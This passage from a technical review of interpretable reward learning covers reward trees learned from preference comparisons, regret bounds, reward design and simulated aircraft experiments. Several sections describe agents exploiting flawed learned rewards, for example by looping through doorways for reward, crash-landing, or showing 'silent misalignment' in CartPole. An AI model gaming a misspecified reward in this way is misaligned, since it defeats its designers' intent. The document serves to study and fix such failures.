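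The guarantee quickly weakens or disappears in less favourable cases. With two distances and 20 leaves, regret can be at most 4,500 out of a range of 20,000. The straight line fitted to the altitude penalty is off by 50 at the threshold, so the limit on regret is 10,000, the full range of that penalty.

### Why a small average error guarantees nothing

Researchers can rarely check the largest error, because it may be at a step that nobody tested, so they measure an average instead. A small average error can still lead to very bad behaviour. Suppose a learned reward for the distance task is exactly right on 9,999 of 10,000 evenly spaced test points. At the last point, distance 100, it gives +1 instead of −100. The average error is about 0.01 and the root-mean-square error is 1.01, so this reward is more accurate than the 20-leaf tree on both measures. But the agent jumps to distance 100, because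 nowhere else has a reward above 0, and its true return is −10,000, the worst possible.

The test gave that point a weight of one in 10,000, but the agent spends all its time there. The average error over the agent's own behaviour is therefore 10,000 times the test's, or 101 per step. The factor for poor coverage in Gleave and colleagues' regret guarantee would be at least 10,000 here, and adding test points from the same distribution would not reduce it. Testing on the behaviour the agent ends up with does help, but nobody knows what that behaviour is until the agent has trained.

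The readable forms go wrong in different ways outside their data. The fitted altitude line gives −50 at altitude 50 and 1,375 at altitude 1,000, far more than any reward in the data it was fitted to. A tree whose leaves hold averages cannot give a reward above its highest leaf value, but it gives the same reward to everything a leaf covers, including situations missing from the data. A leaf defined only by "distance below 5" gives a gentle approach and a full-speed collision the same reward, even if no collision was ever compared. A reader can see that the rule leaves out speed.

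### Errors that cost nothing

A tree with larger errors can also lead to less regret. Suppose the 20-leaf tree is replaced by a two-leaf tree that splits only at a distance of 0.5. With evenly spread data, its leaves hold about −0.25 and −50. The largest error is almost 50, so the limit on regret is nearly 10,000, which is too high to be useful. Yet an agent trained on this tree jumps to within 0.5 of the target and stays there, and its regret is at most 50, a tenth of what is possible with the 20-leaf tree. The regret is low because the two-leaf tree is precise in the region where the agent ends up, even though it is wrong nearly everywhere else.

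Gleave and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. All policies then earn the same return, so even an absurd reward causes no regret. A measure that ignores how the environment works therefore cannot show that a reward is harmful.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, used this to decide which questions to ask people. In their introductory example, a robot has four moves to collect food and doesn't know which foods its owner likes. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. In general, a policy's return is the sum, over all states, of how often it visits each one times the reward there. The difference between two policies is then

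Σ (visits by policy 1 − visits by policy 2) × reward

An error in a state that both policies visit equally often is multiplied by zero.

Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and trains a candidate policy for each of several rewards drawn from it. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most. They tested it with a simulated expert on two robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the average regrets were:

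| How questions were chosen | Swimmer | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn the reward everywhere | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| To tell good policies apart | 2.4 | 2.2 |

In the swimmer task, the reward model that led to much better policies was not necessarily more accurate overall. The other methods spread their questions along the entire corridor, including parts that mattered little for improving the policy.

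The method's advantage was small in a simple driving task. On a set of standard robot tasks with neural reward models, it did better on average but worse than random questions in a few cases. It was also slow, taking about 40 hours per run in the corridors, compared with two or three for the alternatives. A faster version that trained its candidates only once still had lower regret than the alternatives.

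Concentrating on what matters is even more important for a small readable model, because it has so few parts. Twenty leaves may be enough if most of them cover the states where plausible policies differ. However, Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward learned for one environment may not generalise well to others. If a wall moved and the robot could reach the pear, the model's reward for the pear would be a guess, but it would look just as definite to a reader as the reward for the apple.

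### Correct rewards that teach slowly

The regret limit assumes that training finds the best policy, and flat rewards make that less likely. The two-leaf tree works well for an agent that can jump anywhere, but an agent that starts at distance 80 and moves by small random steps gets −50 repeatedly, with no sign of which way to go.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for language models, where an action is a complete answer to a prompt. Training by policy gradient (small adjustments that make highly rewarded answers more likely) is slow when the reward has low variance over the answers the model is currently likely to give. This variance depends on how far apart the reward model scores those answers, whereas accuracy depends only on how it ranks them. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in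 proportion to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one that has higher variance.

A reward model may suit one agent but not another, because the variance of its rewards depends on what the agent already does. A reward tree gives zero variance whenever all of an agent's current attempts fall in one leaf, so a tree with fine steps near the target could work well for a competent agent but give a beginner almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues' experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported the theory. A learned reward with higher variance sometimes trained a better model than the true reward did.

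Some errors speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses the same kind of training and finds that the policy can shift probability towards mediocre answers, which can delay progress for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that scores mediocre answers too low can therefore help by making the policy less likely to stall on them. Errors have a negligible effect on answers that already have a low learned reward or that the initial policy is very unlikely to give. By analogy, a coarse tree might do little harm if it puts mediocre and terrible behaviour in the same leaf, but more if it groups mediocre behaviour with excellent behaviour. Average error over all behaviour doesn't distinguish between these mistakes.

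### Few rewards or fast learning

If sparse rewards are easy to read and dense ones are easy to learn from, a designer has to balance the two. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a thesis that includes a 2021 paper written with three colleagues, treats this as an optimisation problem. A teacher knows the true reward and the best policy, and designs a new reward with three properties:

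- *Invariance*: any policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the original.
- *Sparseness*: apart from the goal, at most B states have a reward other than zero.
- *Informativeness*: the agent can tell good actions from bad ones without looking far ahead.

To measure informativeness, Devidze defines Q_h(s, a) as the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for h steps. The gap between the best action and a worse one is

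gap_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, best action) − Q_h(s, a)

With a single reward at a distant goal, this gap is zero for small h, because neither action leads to any reward that soon. The measure subtracts points wherever the short-term gap is smaller than the true long-term one:

informativeness = − Σ max(0, long-term gap − gap_h)

The sum runs over states, inferior actions and several values of h. The highest possible score is 0. Shaping reaches 0 when Φ, the value assigned to each state, is the best return attainable from that state. The best action then also has the highest immediate reward, so the agent never needs to look ahead. But this requires assigning a number to almost every state.

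For a fixed set of rewarded states, finding the best values is a concave problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. Choosing the states is harder. Devidze's algorithm adds them one at a time, always picking the state that raises informativeness most.

The main experiment used a 7 × 7 grid divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 for leaving through the goal in one corner. The agent's moves went wrong 10% of the time. The table shows how many episodes it needed to reach 95% of the attainable reward, averaged over 40 runs.

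| Reward | States with a reward | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, goal only | 1 | 20,570 |
| Designed, 3 extra states | 4 | 1,514 |
| Designed, 5 extra states | 6 | 822 |
| Designed, no limit on states | 49 | 90 |
| Shaping with the best attainable return | 49 | 15 |
| 5 extra states and values chosen by hand | 6 | never |
| 5 extra states chosen by hand, values optimised | 6 | 14,252 |

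Five well-chosen states made learning 25 times faster than the original reward, and full shaping made it another 55 times faster. Sparseness therefore trades off against speed, but most of the time saved came from the first few states. The algorithm chose doorways between rooms, though no one had marked them as important.

The hand-made reward was short and looked sensible, but an agent could earn more from it by looping than by finishing. It gave +1 for the best action and −1 for the others in the four doorways and one other state. Leaving aside random slips, an agent that keeps stepping back and forth through a doorway can collect +1 every second step. With the experiment's discount of 0.95, this is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, which is more than the 10 for finishing. Each number in this reward is easy to read, but a reader has to think about loops to notice the problem. Optimising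 the values for the same states removed the error. The agent then needed only 773 episodes to reach 75%, but was slow to reach 95%.

In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key on a line and carry it to a goal. Devidze merged the line's continuous positions into 20 intervals, with and without the key, before designing the reward. The agent failed to learn from the original reward but learned well with extra rewards in five cells. One of these, a large reward for picking up the key, is easy to understand.

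Devidze proves that merging states causes regret of at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² plus a term for differences in how merged states lead to one another, where ε is the largest difference in reward between states in the same cell. For cells 5 units wide in the distance task with γ = 0.99, the first term alone is 100,000, ten times the range of returns. The limit for a reward tree is only 500 because it merges states in the reward but not in the model of how the agent moves.

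The experiments assume a teacher who already knows the best policy, so they don't show how to learn a readable reward from people. They also measure readability by counting the states with non-zero reward, which suits a table of separate values but not a formula. For example, a reward equal to minus the distance to the goal is non-zero almost everywhere, yet it is one of the easiest to read. The conflict between readable and informative rewards therefore comes partly from the form of the reward. A tree needs more leaves to guide the agent at every step, while a weighted sum or formula may need only one term.

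Devidze's later method redesigns the reward as the agent improves, under constraints that can include a tree structure. This addresses the problem that a reward may be informative for one agent and not another, but it means a person has to read several rewards instead of one.

Shaping is another way to avoid trading accuracy for interpretability. It never changes which policies are best, so Φ can be a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers could write or learn a short reward for people to inspect and train the agent on that reward plus the shaping, and the short reward would still determine the best policies. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent that stops training early, and some of that agent's habits may come from the shaping, which nobody can interpret.

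## Reward trees for simulated aircraft handling

Simulated fast jets are used in the most detailed experiments on how much harm a tree's steps and flat regions do. These experiments grew out of a smaller study, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, in which Bewley and Lecue (2022) were the first to learn reward trees from people's comparisons.

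### An hour of feedback

Bewley and Lecue used four environments. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft gently on a pad. They built the other two themselves. FoodLava is a small maze with food in one corner and lava along one side, and RoboCar is a simulated car that has to drive around four obstacles to reach a goal. The trees used basic measurements such as position, speed and distance to the goal. Each tree learned from 600 to 620 comparisons, or about an hour of a person's time.

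Bewley and Lecue first recorded an agent as it learned from each environment's own reward. An oracle with the same reward then compared pairs of these recordings. Agents trained on the resulting reward trees matched the original agents on Pendulum and RoboCar and did slightly worse on LunarLander and FoodLava. The researchers trained no neural reward model for comparison, so these results show that trees can work but don't measure how much performance is lost by using a tree instead of a neural network.

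62 volunteers then took the oracle's place, each rating ten pairs of videos per environment. On Pendulum and LunarLander, agents trained from their answers did almost as well as those trained from the oracle's labels. On the other two tasks, the agents did poorly. In FoodLava, the agent got through most of the maze and then stopped, because the tree gave the same high reward to the entire upper third. Most of the recorded agents that reached the upper third had gone on to the food, so the comparisons gave little evidence that the last stretch mattered. This is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a model rewards something that merely accompanies good behaviour.

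The RoboCar tree sensibly gave the most reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller reward within 5.84. Further out, it penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor around its starting line, and inside the corridor it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue traced both rules to the recordings. The car always started facing right, so most successful drives went straight ahead. Successful drivers also had to turn away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while many failures drove directly at it and got stuck. The agent trained on this tree sometimes drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind it. A neural reward model could have had the same flaw, but the cause would have been much harder to find.

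In a final experiment, one of the researchers compared examples of the agent's behaviour while it was still learning. At first, the researchers stopped updating the tree after 100 attempts. The agent kept scoring well on the learned reward, but its true return gradually fell. In LunarLander, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over 190 attempts, the new tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the agent landed softly. A tree could therefore express a good reward for this task, and the first one failed because the comparisons were made too early.

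### From comparisons to a tree

Bewley and colleagues improved the method and applied it to the aircraft simulator. A tree with hard thresholds has no gradient to follow, so they build it in four steps, each with its own simpler goal. Kalra and Brown criticise this procedure as complex and train their trees by gradient descent instead.

The method first gives each trajectory i a return estimate g_i, without using information about what happened in it. It chooses the estimates that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, treating each as an adjustable number rather than a sum of rewards. The researchers then shift the estimates so that they all have the same sign. In the landing task, where the agent can end the attempt by reaching the runway, they use this shift to make every reward negative, because positive rewards would encourage the agent to stay in the air.

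The next step turns these estimates into rewards for the leaves. It spreads each trajectory's estimate evenly over its T_i steps, then averages over all the steps that fall in a leaf:

leaf reward = Σ (steps of trajectory i in the leaf × g_i / T_i) / (all steps in the leaf)

Suppose the true reward is 1 in good states and 0 in bad ones. One 20-step trajectory spends 15 steps in good states and another spends 5, and the method correctly estimates their returns as 15 and 5. The good leaf gets (15 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.25) / 20 = 0.625, and the bad leaf gets (5 × 0.75 + 15 × 0.25) / 20 = 0.375. The leaves are in the right order, but the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.25, because each leaf's reward is an average over whole trajectories, which include steps in the other leaf.

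Least squares would find the leaf values that best reproduce the returns, here exactly 1 and 0. Bewley and Lecue tried it and found it brittle, because it gave extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, even for a single step. Sharing credit equally across a trajectory is more stable, but it doesn't identify which part of a successful attempt earned the credit, which helps to explain the FoodLava failure.

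The method grows the tree from a single leaf, repeatedly adding the best available split. With 200 trajectories of 20 steps and 30 features, the first split alone has up to about 120,000 candidates. Bewley and Lecue used the same rule as CART, choosing the split that most reduces the variance of the return estimates within leaves. That rule is fast, but it can favour a split that reduces variance without correcting any predictions. The newer rule chooses the split that leaves the tree with the fewest incorrectly predicted preferences. Growth stops at 100 leaves or when no single split reduces the number of errors.

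This rule can stop the tree's growth too soon. In the earlier example, a step earns 1 only if the aircraft is both on course and level. Suppose clip A has one step where the aircraft is both and one where it is neither, while clip B has one step where it is only on course and one where it is only level. The person prefers A, and this is the only comparison. A split on either feature puts one step from each clip in each leaf, so both clips get the same total and the tree never grows. A tree that split on both features would predict the preference correctly. Larger data sets usually offer some split that helps, but Bewley and colleagues list a less short-sighted way to grow the tree among the improvements to look for.

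Finally, the method prunes the tree. It removes questions one at a time until only one leaf is left, then keeps the version with the lowest value of

share of preferences predicted wrongly + 0.005 × number of leaves

The method therefore keeps an extra leaf only if it corrects at least 5 preferences in 1,000. It repeats all four steps after every new trajectory and regrows the tree from a single leaf each time, because extending the old tree had locked in poor early choices.

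### Three flying tasks

In *Follow*, the aircraft has to turn around and join another one flying in a straight line. In *Chase*, it pursues an aircraft that moves erratically, and in *Land* it approaches a runway. Bewley and colleagues gave the oracle a different kind of true reward for each task. For Follow and Chase, these are the weighted sum and the formula with an altitude penalty shown earlier. Land's is the most complicated:

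reward = −(0.05 × sideways offset + 0.05 × altitude + heading error + roll + 0.5 × pitch error
+ 0.25 × (yaw rate + roll rate + pitch rate)
+ 0.1 × g-force + 0.025 × thrust + 0.05 × change in thrust
+ 1 if moving away from the runway + 2 if climbing
+ 1 if sideways offset is above 10 + 10 if altitude is below 0.6)

The researchers spent several hours adjusting these formulas until the resulting flights looked reasonable. The reward models had to learn which of the 30 features mattered. Follow's formula uses 3, Chase's 4 and Land's 13.

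Each run produced 200 trajectories, and the oracle compared each new one with about five earlier ones, for a total of 1,000 preferences. In the main experiments, the oracle's preferences were always correct. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with each of three reward models: a tree grown with the new rule, a tree grown with the old one, and the three-layer neural network. The agent and the method for choosing comparisons were the same for all three.

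The agent was a planner that had learned from 100,000 random steps how the aircraft responds to the controls. Before each move, about once a second, it simulated many sequences of ten actions and took the first action of the most promising one. Planning probably helps the trees, because their regions of constant reward are harder for agents that learn by trial and error.

Using a planner also makes it practical for people to give the feedback. On Follow, Bewley and colleagues replaced the planner with an agent that learned by trial and error, which needed about 50,000 attempts to do as well as the planner did in 200. A run took 9 hours instead of an hour or less, so a person giving feedback would have waited most of a working day. With this agent, the old kind of tree seemed to do best of the three reward models in short runs and worst in long ones, so the ranking of reward models may depend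 on how long the agent trains.

### What the trees lost

The researchers report policy return as an *oracle regret ratio*:

regret ratio = (return with true reward − return with learned reward) / (return with true reward − return of random policy)

If an agent planning with the true reward earns −200, an agent using the learned reward earns −320 and a random policy earns −1,200, the ratio is 120 / 1,000 = 0.12. A negative ratio means the learned reward led to better flying than the true one. The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

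| Task | Neural network | Tree, new rule | Tree, old rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The network had the lowest median on every task. The newer trees, with only about 20 leaves each, lost between 4% and 12% of the distance between ideal and random flying. The negative ratios may come from better shaping.

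Changing the growth rule closed more than half of the gap between the old trees and the network on Follow and Chase, and about a quarter of it on Land. Both the old and new models were trees, so much of the original gap came from the method used to find the tree. The remaining gap may have the same cause. Nobody searched for the best possible 20-leaf tree on these tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how small the gap could be.

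The researchers also plotted 500 flights for the best run of each model. On Follow, flights with the best new tree looked almost identical to the network's, although their ratios differed. On Chase, the aircraft dropped below the safe altitude in only 8 of 500 flights. With the old rule, the aircraft sometimes failed to reach its position on Follow and didn't reliably straighten up.

### Better predictions, worse flying

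On Follow and Land, the newer trees predicted the direction of the oracle's preferences more accurately than the network did, but the agents that used them flew worse, as measured by policy return.

This is partly because the test favoured the trees. Their growth rule directly minimises the number of wrong predictions, while the network minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. The researchers also counted errors on the same comparisons they had used to build the models. For a fairer test, they generated 200 new trajectories of varied quality for each task and checked how well each model reproduced the oracle's ranking of them. On this test, the network was sometimes slightly better than the newer trees and sometimes about the same.

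A comparison also tests only the total reward over a whole flight. Suppose a tree for Follow checks only whether the distance is below 50. Better flights usually get within 50 sooner and spend more steps there, so this tree could rank many pairs correctly. But once the aircraft is within 50, coming closer earns it no more reward. Bewley and colleagues found that models whose rankings differed more from the oracle's tended to produce worse policies, but not in every case.

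The gap between trees and the network was widest on Follow, whose linear reward is hard to approximate with a tree's steps, and narrowest on Land, whose reward has the most terms and jumps. Bewley and colleagues say that this trend needs further experiments, although they state it as a finding in their conclusion. The caution is justified, because there are only three tasks and they differ in more than the shape of their rewards. The ratio also depends on how badly a random policy does. If a random policy earns an especially low return on Land, the same loss of return gives a smaller ratio there. Bewley and colleagues also did not test a linear reward model, which could have matched the true reward on Follow exactly and been easier to read than a tree. The result on Follow is therefore evidence against trees for that task, but not against interpretable models in general.

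### Mistakes and small budgets

The main experiments used an ideal oracle and ample data. The researchers then made the conditions harder in four ways, with five runs for each setting. They reduced the number of comparisons, reduced the number of trajectories, made the oracle sometimes choose wrongly, or made it give less weight to the early part of a flight.

Both kinds of model could be trained on a quarter of the original data without a major drop in performance, and the oracle could get about 20% of its answers wrong before results fell significantly. The network was still better in most settings, but its lead over the trees tended to shrink as conditions got harder. With noisy answers, however, this trend did not appear in how well the models ranked trajectories.

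This agrees with the argument that simple models lose less when data are scarce or noisy. The support is modest, because the differences were small and, with only five runs, could owe a lot to chance. The trees' results varied less from setting to setting, though, and fewer of their runs went badly wrong. That would matter to someone who could collect human feedback only once.

### Reading the Chase tree

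To show what can be learned from reading a tree, the researchers examined their best Chase tree, which has 17 leaves. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.90 with the true rewards over the flights from its own training run. It uses all four features in the true reward, mostly in sensible ways, and gives a low reward to any altitude below 50.

However, the tree did not capture the ideal distance of 20. The lowest distance in any of its questions is 43.3, so none of its distance rules discourages the agent from flying into the aircraft it is chasing. The regret ratio for this run does not reflect the problem. It was −0.011, which means that the agent did slightly better than one with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the data contained too few comparisons to reveal the ideal distance, and that choosing them more deliberately might help.

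Another leaf gives a surprisingly good reward to aircraft more than 73 units away. Only one step in the data set falls in this leaf. That step came from the eighth-best of the 200 flights, and the method gave the leaf that flight's average reward. An agent could exploit such a leaf, but a person who saw that it rests on one step could remove it.

The tree also uses features that the true reward doesn't. For example, it penalises a positive closing speed, which means the other aircraft is getting further away. This is another case of causal confusion, but it may help here because the tree penalises the agent before the distance has grown.

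A reader can also trace a reward back to the oracle's answers. The leaf for flying too low contains 30 steps from four flights. The oracle made 49 comparisons between flights that visited this leaf and flights that visited the neighbouring one, and always chose the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. The researchers also turned the tree's rules into a short commentary on one flight, which a trainee pilot could learn from. In it, the reward rises for 16 steps as the aircraft closes in, then falls sharply when the aircraft drops below an altitude of 50.

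The people who read the tree had built the system and knew the true formula, so they could see that 43.3 should have been 20. A pilot would have to notice from experience that the tree ignores short distances, and no one has tested whether pilots would.

### What the simulation made easy

Bewley and Lecue collected human answers but didn't compare their trees with a neural network. Bewley and colleagues made that comparison, but used only synthetic answers. Neither study shows how much worse a tree performs than a network when both learn from people.

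The aircraft features also made the problem easier, because aerospace engineers helped choose them and the features included everything the oracle's formulas used. The simulator had simplified physics, and the researchers do not claim it is realistic. They planned to test the method with real experts next.

### Trees and Gaussian processes

Some evidence from real people comes from the related problem of finding the option a person likes best with as few comparisons as possible. Researchers usually solve it with a *Gaussian process*, a flexible model that predicts a score for every option and how uncertain that score is. The model typically assumes that similar options have similar scores. Like a neural network, it is hard to interpret. *DT-PBO* (2025) uses a decision tree instead.

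The options here are single points, not flights made up of many steps, so there is no credit to divide. For each possible split, the method looks at the comparisons in a node and computes

score = |share with only the winner on the right − share with only the loser on the right|

If only the winner is on the right in 70 of 100 comparisons, only the loser is on the right in 10, and both options are on the same side in 20, the score is 0.6. Once the tree has separated the two options in a comparison, the method ignores that comparison when choosing splits further down, which keeps the tree small. The method then fits all the leaf values jointly, using every comparison between options in different leaves.

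The researchers tested the tree against two Gaussian process models on eight standard mathematical functions with two to six inputs. Each function represented a person's hidden preferences. The models started with 20 comparisons and chose 200 more, and the researchers measured the gap between the best option each model found and the true maximum. They also measured how rugged each function was, or how sharply it bends over short distances.

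| Function | Ruggedness | Tree compared with Gaussian processes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hartmann | 8 | slightly worse |
| Rosenbrock | 11 | slightly worse |
| Branin | 24 | similar |
| Schwefel | 231 | better |
| Levy | 259 | similar |
| Michalewicz | 489 | similar |
| Holder | 703 | better |
| De Jong | 1,162 | better |

The tree did worse than the Gaussian process on the two smoothest functions and better on the two most rugged. This resembles the trend in the aircraft tasks and suggests that smoothness matters more than linearity. The Rosenbrock function is smooth but far from linear, and a tree needs many small rectangles to follow its thin, curved ridge of good options. The comparison with the aircraft tasks isn't direct, because a Gaussian process relies on smoothness more explicitly than a neural network does.

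The number of inputs also matters. On Rosenbrock and Levy, the tree fell behind with more than about seven or eight inputs, while on Schwefel and Michalewicz all the models continued to perform similarly. The aircraft trees could use 30 features, although the true rewards depended on far fewer. Increasing the depth beyond four to six improved results only on Michalewicz, and only slightly. The researchers consider depths of four to six interpretable, but a full tree of depth six has 64 leaves, about three times as many as the aircraft trees.

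The data on real preferences came from people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The models learned from part of each person's data and predicted the rest. The readable tree was right 88.8% of the time, and the Gaussian process 89.5%. Both models predicted new answers poorly on a survey about breast cancer screening, where they had only 16 comparisons per person to learn from.

In the last example, the task was to rank patient messages by medical urgency. A language model that compared the messages directly agreed with the expert labels 65.0% of the time. When the same model extracted 11 features from each message and a tree made the decision, agreement rose to 69.9%. The best result in earlier work, from a language model trained for the task, was about 73%.

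The most important of the 11 features was the language model's estimate of how much action a message called for. Without it, the tree's accuracy fell to 52.3%, barely better than guessing. A doctor can read every question in the tree, but nobody can see how the language model arrives at its answer to the most important one.

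## Differentiable trees on CartPole, digit images and Atari games

The aircraft trees could use short questions because engineers had already turned each moment of flight into 30 named features. A video frame has thousands of pixels, and the brightness of any one of them reveals almost nothing about what is happening. In *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, a 2022 workshop paper, Kalra and Brown described reward trees that learn their questions from raw images, and tried them on two tasks. In the full study, they compare the trees with neural reward models on CartPole, grids of handwritten digits and two Atari games.

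### How an input reaches a leaf

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, had described this kind of tree for classifying images. In Kalra and Brown's version, each branch i calculates the probability that an input goes left:

p_i(x) = σ(β(x · w_i + b_i)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the list of input numbers, x · w_i is their sum weighted by the branch's learned weights, and b_i is a learned constant. The number β controls how sharply the branch separates inputs into left and right. If x · w_i + b_i is 0.5, the input goes left with probability 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 10.

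A branch in a differentiable tree uses every input at once, unlike a branch in an aircraft tree, which tests one feature. With two inputs, it divides the possible states with a straight line. With a 28 × 28 image, it has 784 weights, which a person can view as a picture. For Atari, Kalra and Brown used a more powerful branch that first passes the image through a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each patch matches them. The branch then shrinks the negative responses and takes a weighted sum of the results.

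The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose a tree has two levels of branches and leaves worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 from left to right. For one image, the probability of going left is 60% at the root, 90% at the left branch and 20% at the right branch. The leaves then have probabilities of 0.54, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.32. The soft output, the average of the leaf values weighted by these probabilities, is 1.82. The hard output is 3, the value of the most probable leaf. If a slightly different image lowers the root's probability from 60% to 40%, the soft output falls to 1.28, but the hard output falls to 0.

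In a tree of depth four, explaining a hard output takes 4 branches, while explaining a soft output takes all 15. At depth eight, the numbers are 8 and 255. Frosst and Hinton used the hard output because it was easier to explain and averaging made their classifier only marginally more accurate. A reward tree may lose more accuracy with a hard output, because the agent has to learn from the values between the extremes.

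Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. For a *class leaf*, the user lists the allowed rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. For an *interpolation leaf*, the user gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a point between them. In soft output, a class leaf's value is the average of its allowed rewards weighted by their probabilities, so both kinds can take any value in the range. In hard output, an interpolation leaf keeps its value, while a class leaf takes its most probable reward. For example, a class leaf with probability 0.45 on 0, 0.15 on 2 and 0.40 on 3 has a value of 1.5 in soft output and 0 in hard output.

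Training the tree minimises the Bradley-Terry loss of its soft output. The hard output is used only once the agent starts to train, so the version that people can read differs slightly from the one that was fitted to the comparisons.

### The missing track limit

For CartPole, the reward models received the cart's position and the pole's angle. Kalra and Brown recorded an agent acting at random and let every attempt run for 200 steps, even after the pole fell, because an early end would have revealed the true reward. An oracle labelled 2,000 pairs of 20-step clips for training. The tree had three branches and four class leaves with allowed rewards of 0 and 1, and the neural reward model had two layers of 16 units.

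The table shows the return, out of 200, for agents that started near the centre of the track and agents that started at its limit, 2.35 to 2.45 units from the centre. Each mean covers ten training runs. The interquartile mean (IQM) averages only the middle half of the results, so a few extreme runs have little effect on it.

| Reward | Centre, mean | Centre, IQM | Limit, mean | Limit, IQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
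| True reward | 200.0 | 200.0 | 172.0 | 185.3 |
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 200.0 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 200.0 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 179.5 | 20.7 | 8.8 |

From the centre, the readable hard output did as well as the true reward. The network scored lower, but this is weak evidence against its reward because three of its ten agents seem to have collapsed through catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent loses a skill it had learned.

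When the cart started at the track limit, every learned reward failed because the agents could balance the pole but did not keep the cart on the allowed part of the track. The cause was visible in the tree before any agent trained. Kalra and Brown mapped each branch by position and angle, and the maps showed high rewards for small pole angles but no boundary at the 2.4-unit track limit. In the random recordings, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart went too far, so the comparisons contained little evidence that position mattered. They call this *silent misalignment*, by analogy with a silent bug in a program, because the reward is wrong but the agent's behaviour looks right until conditions change.

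More varied recordings alone would not have fixed this tree. On a map of position and angle, the true reward is 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. Each of the tree's three branches draws one straight line, and three lines cannot enclose a rectangle. With hard output, a tree of this size can mark both angle limits or both track limits exactly, but not all four. A tree one level deeper could mark all four by cutting the rectangle along a diagonal and enclosing the two triangles, though a reader might find the diagonal puzzling. The network was larger and also missed the limit, so the biased data would have been enough to cause the failure.

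On their project page, Kalra and Brown describe reward trees as a kind of "alignment debugger" that reveals such problems without the need to train an agent. CartPole demonstrates that advantage poorly because, with only two inputs, anyone can plot the neural network's reward on the same map and look for the same missing boundary. A tree is more useful when there are too many inputs to plot.

Debugging also requires repairing the flaw, and Kalra and Brown leave the repair of a misaligned tree to future work. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) did repair a policy tree in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. They trained the tree to cross a small grid with lava in it. The tree solved the task, but its questions showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava, but not to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the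 goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree could recognise the goal and solve the changed grids.

### Grids of handwritten digits

The next tasks tested whether trees could learn from pictures. Each square of a grid held an image of a handwritten digit, and the digit's value was the true reward for being there. The agent chose to move up, down, left or right, and went in the chosen direction 80% of the time. Kalra and Brown used a tree with four leaves for a 5 × 5 grid with digits from 0 to 3, and a tree with 16 leaves for a 10 × 10 grid with all ten digits. The neural reward model had two convolutional layers and two ordinary ones.

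In the table, preference accuracy is measured on 25,000 held-out comparisons. Return is a percentage of what the best policy earns, averaged over 100 grids. A random policy earned about 8%.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 4 digits | Return, 4 digits | Accuracy, 10 digits | Return, 10 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 99.21% | 99.5% | 92.40% | 97.7% |
| Interpolation leaves, soft | 96.49% | 98.06% | 90.83% | 97.3% |
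| Interpolation leaves, hard | 94.10% | 95.27% | 81.78% | 92.9% |
| Class leaves, soft | 77.57% | 71.7% | 72.71% | 79.6% |
| Class leaves, hard | 77.10% | 71.7% | 68.46% | 79.6% |

On the ten-digit grid, replacing the network with a soft tree lowered return by 0.4 percentage points, and switching that tree to hard output lowered it by another 4.4 points. Using class leaves in the soft tree lowered return by 17.7 points.

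The class leaves failed because training did not find good values for them. With soft output, they can express everything that interpolation leaves can. But in the four-digit tree, the most probable reward in every leaf was 0 or 3, so no leaf stood for a 1 or a 2. All three branches also learned nearly the same visual feature. Kalra and Brown added a penalty to try to spread the digits out, but it made the pictures of the branches harder to read.

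In a still simpler grid, with only 0s and 1s, the allowed rewards are 0 and 1, so the two kinds of leaf have exactly the same formula in soft output. Yet the tree with interpolation leaves reached 99.98% of the best return, while the one with class leaves reached 92.37%. This gap must come from the training settings or from chance, and some of the larger gaps in the table may too. In hard output, the interpolation tree for this grid used a single question and reached 100%, slightly better than the network's 98.2%.

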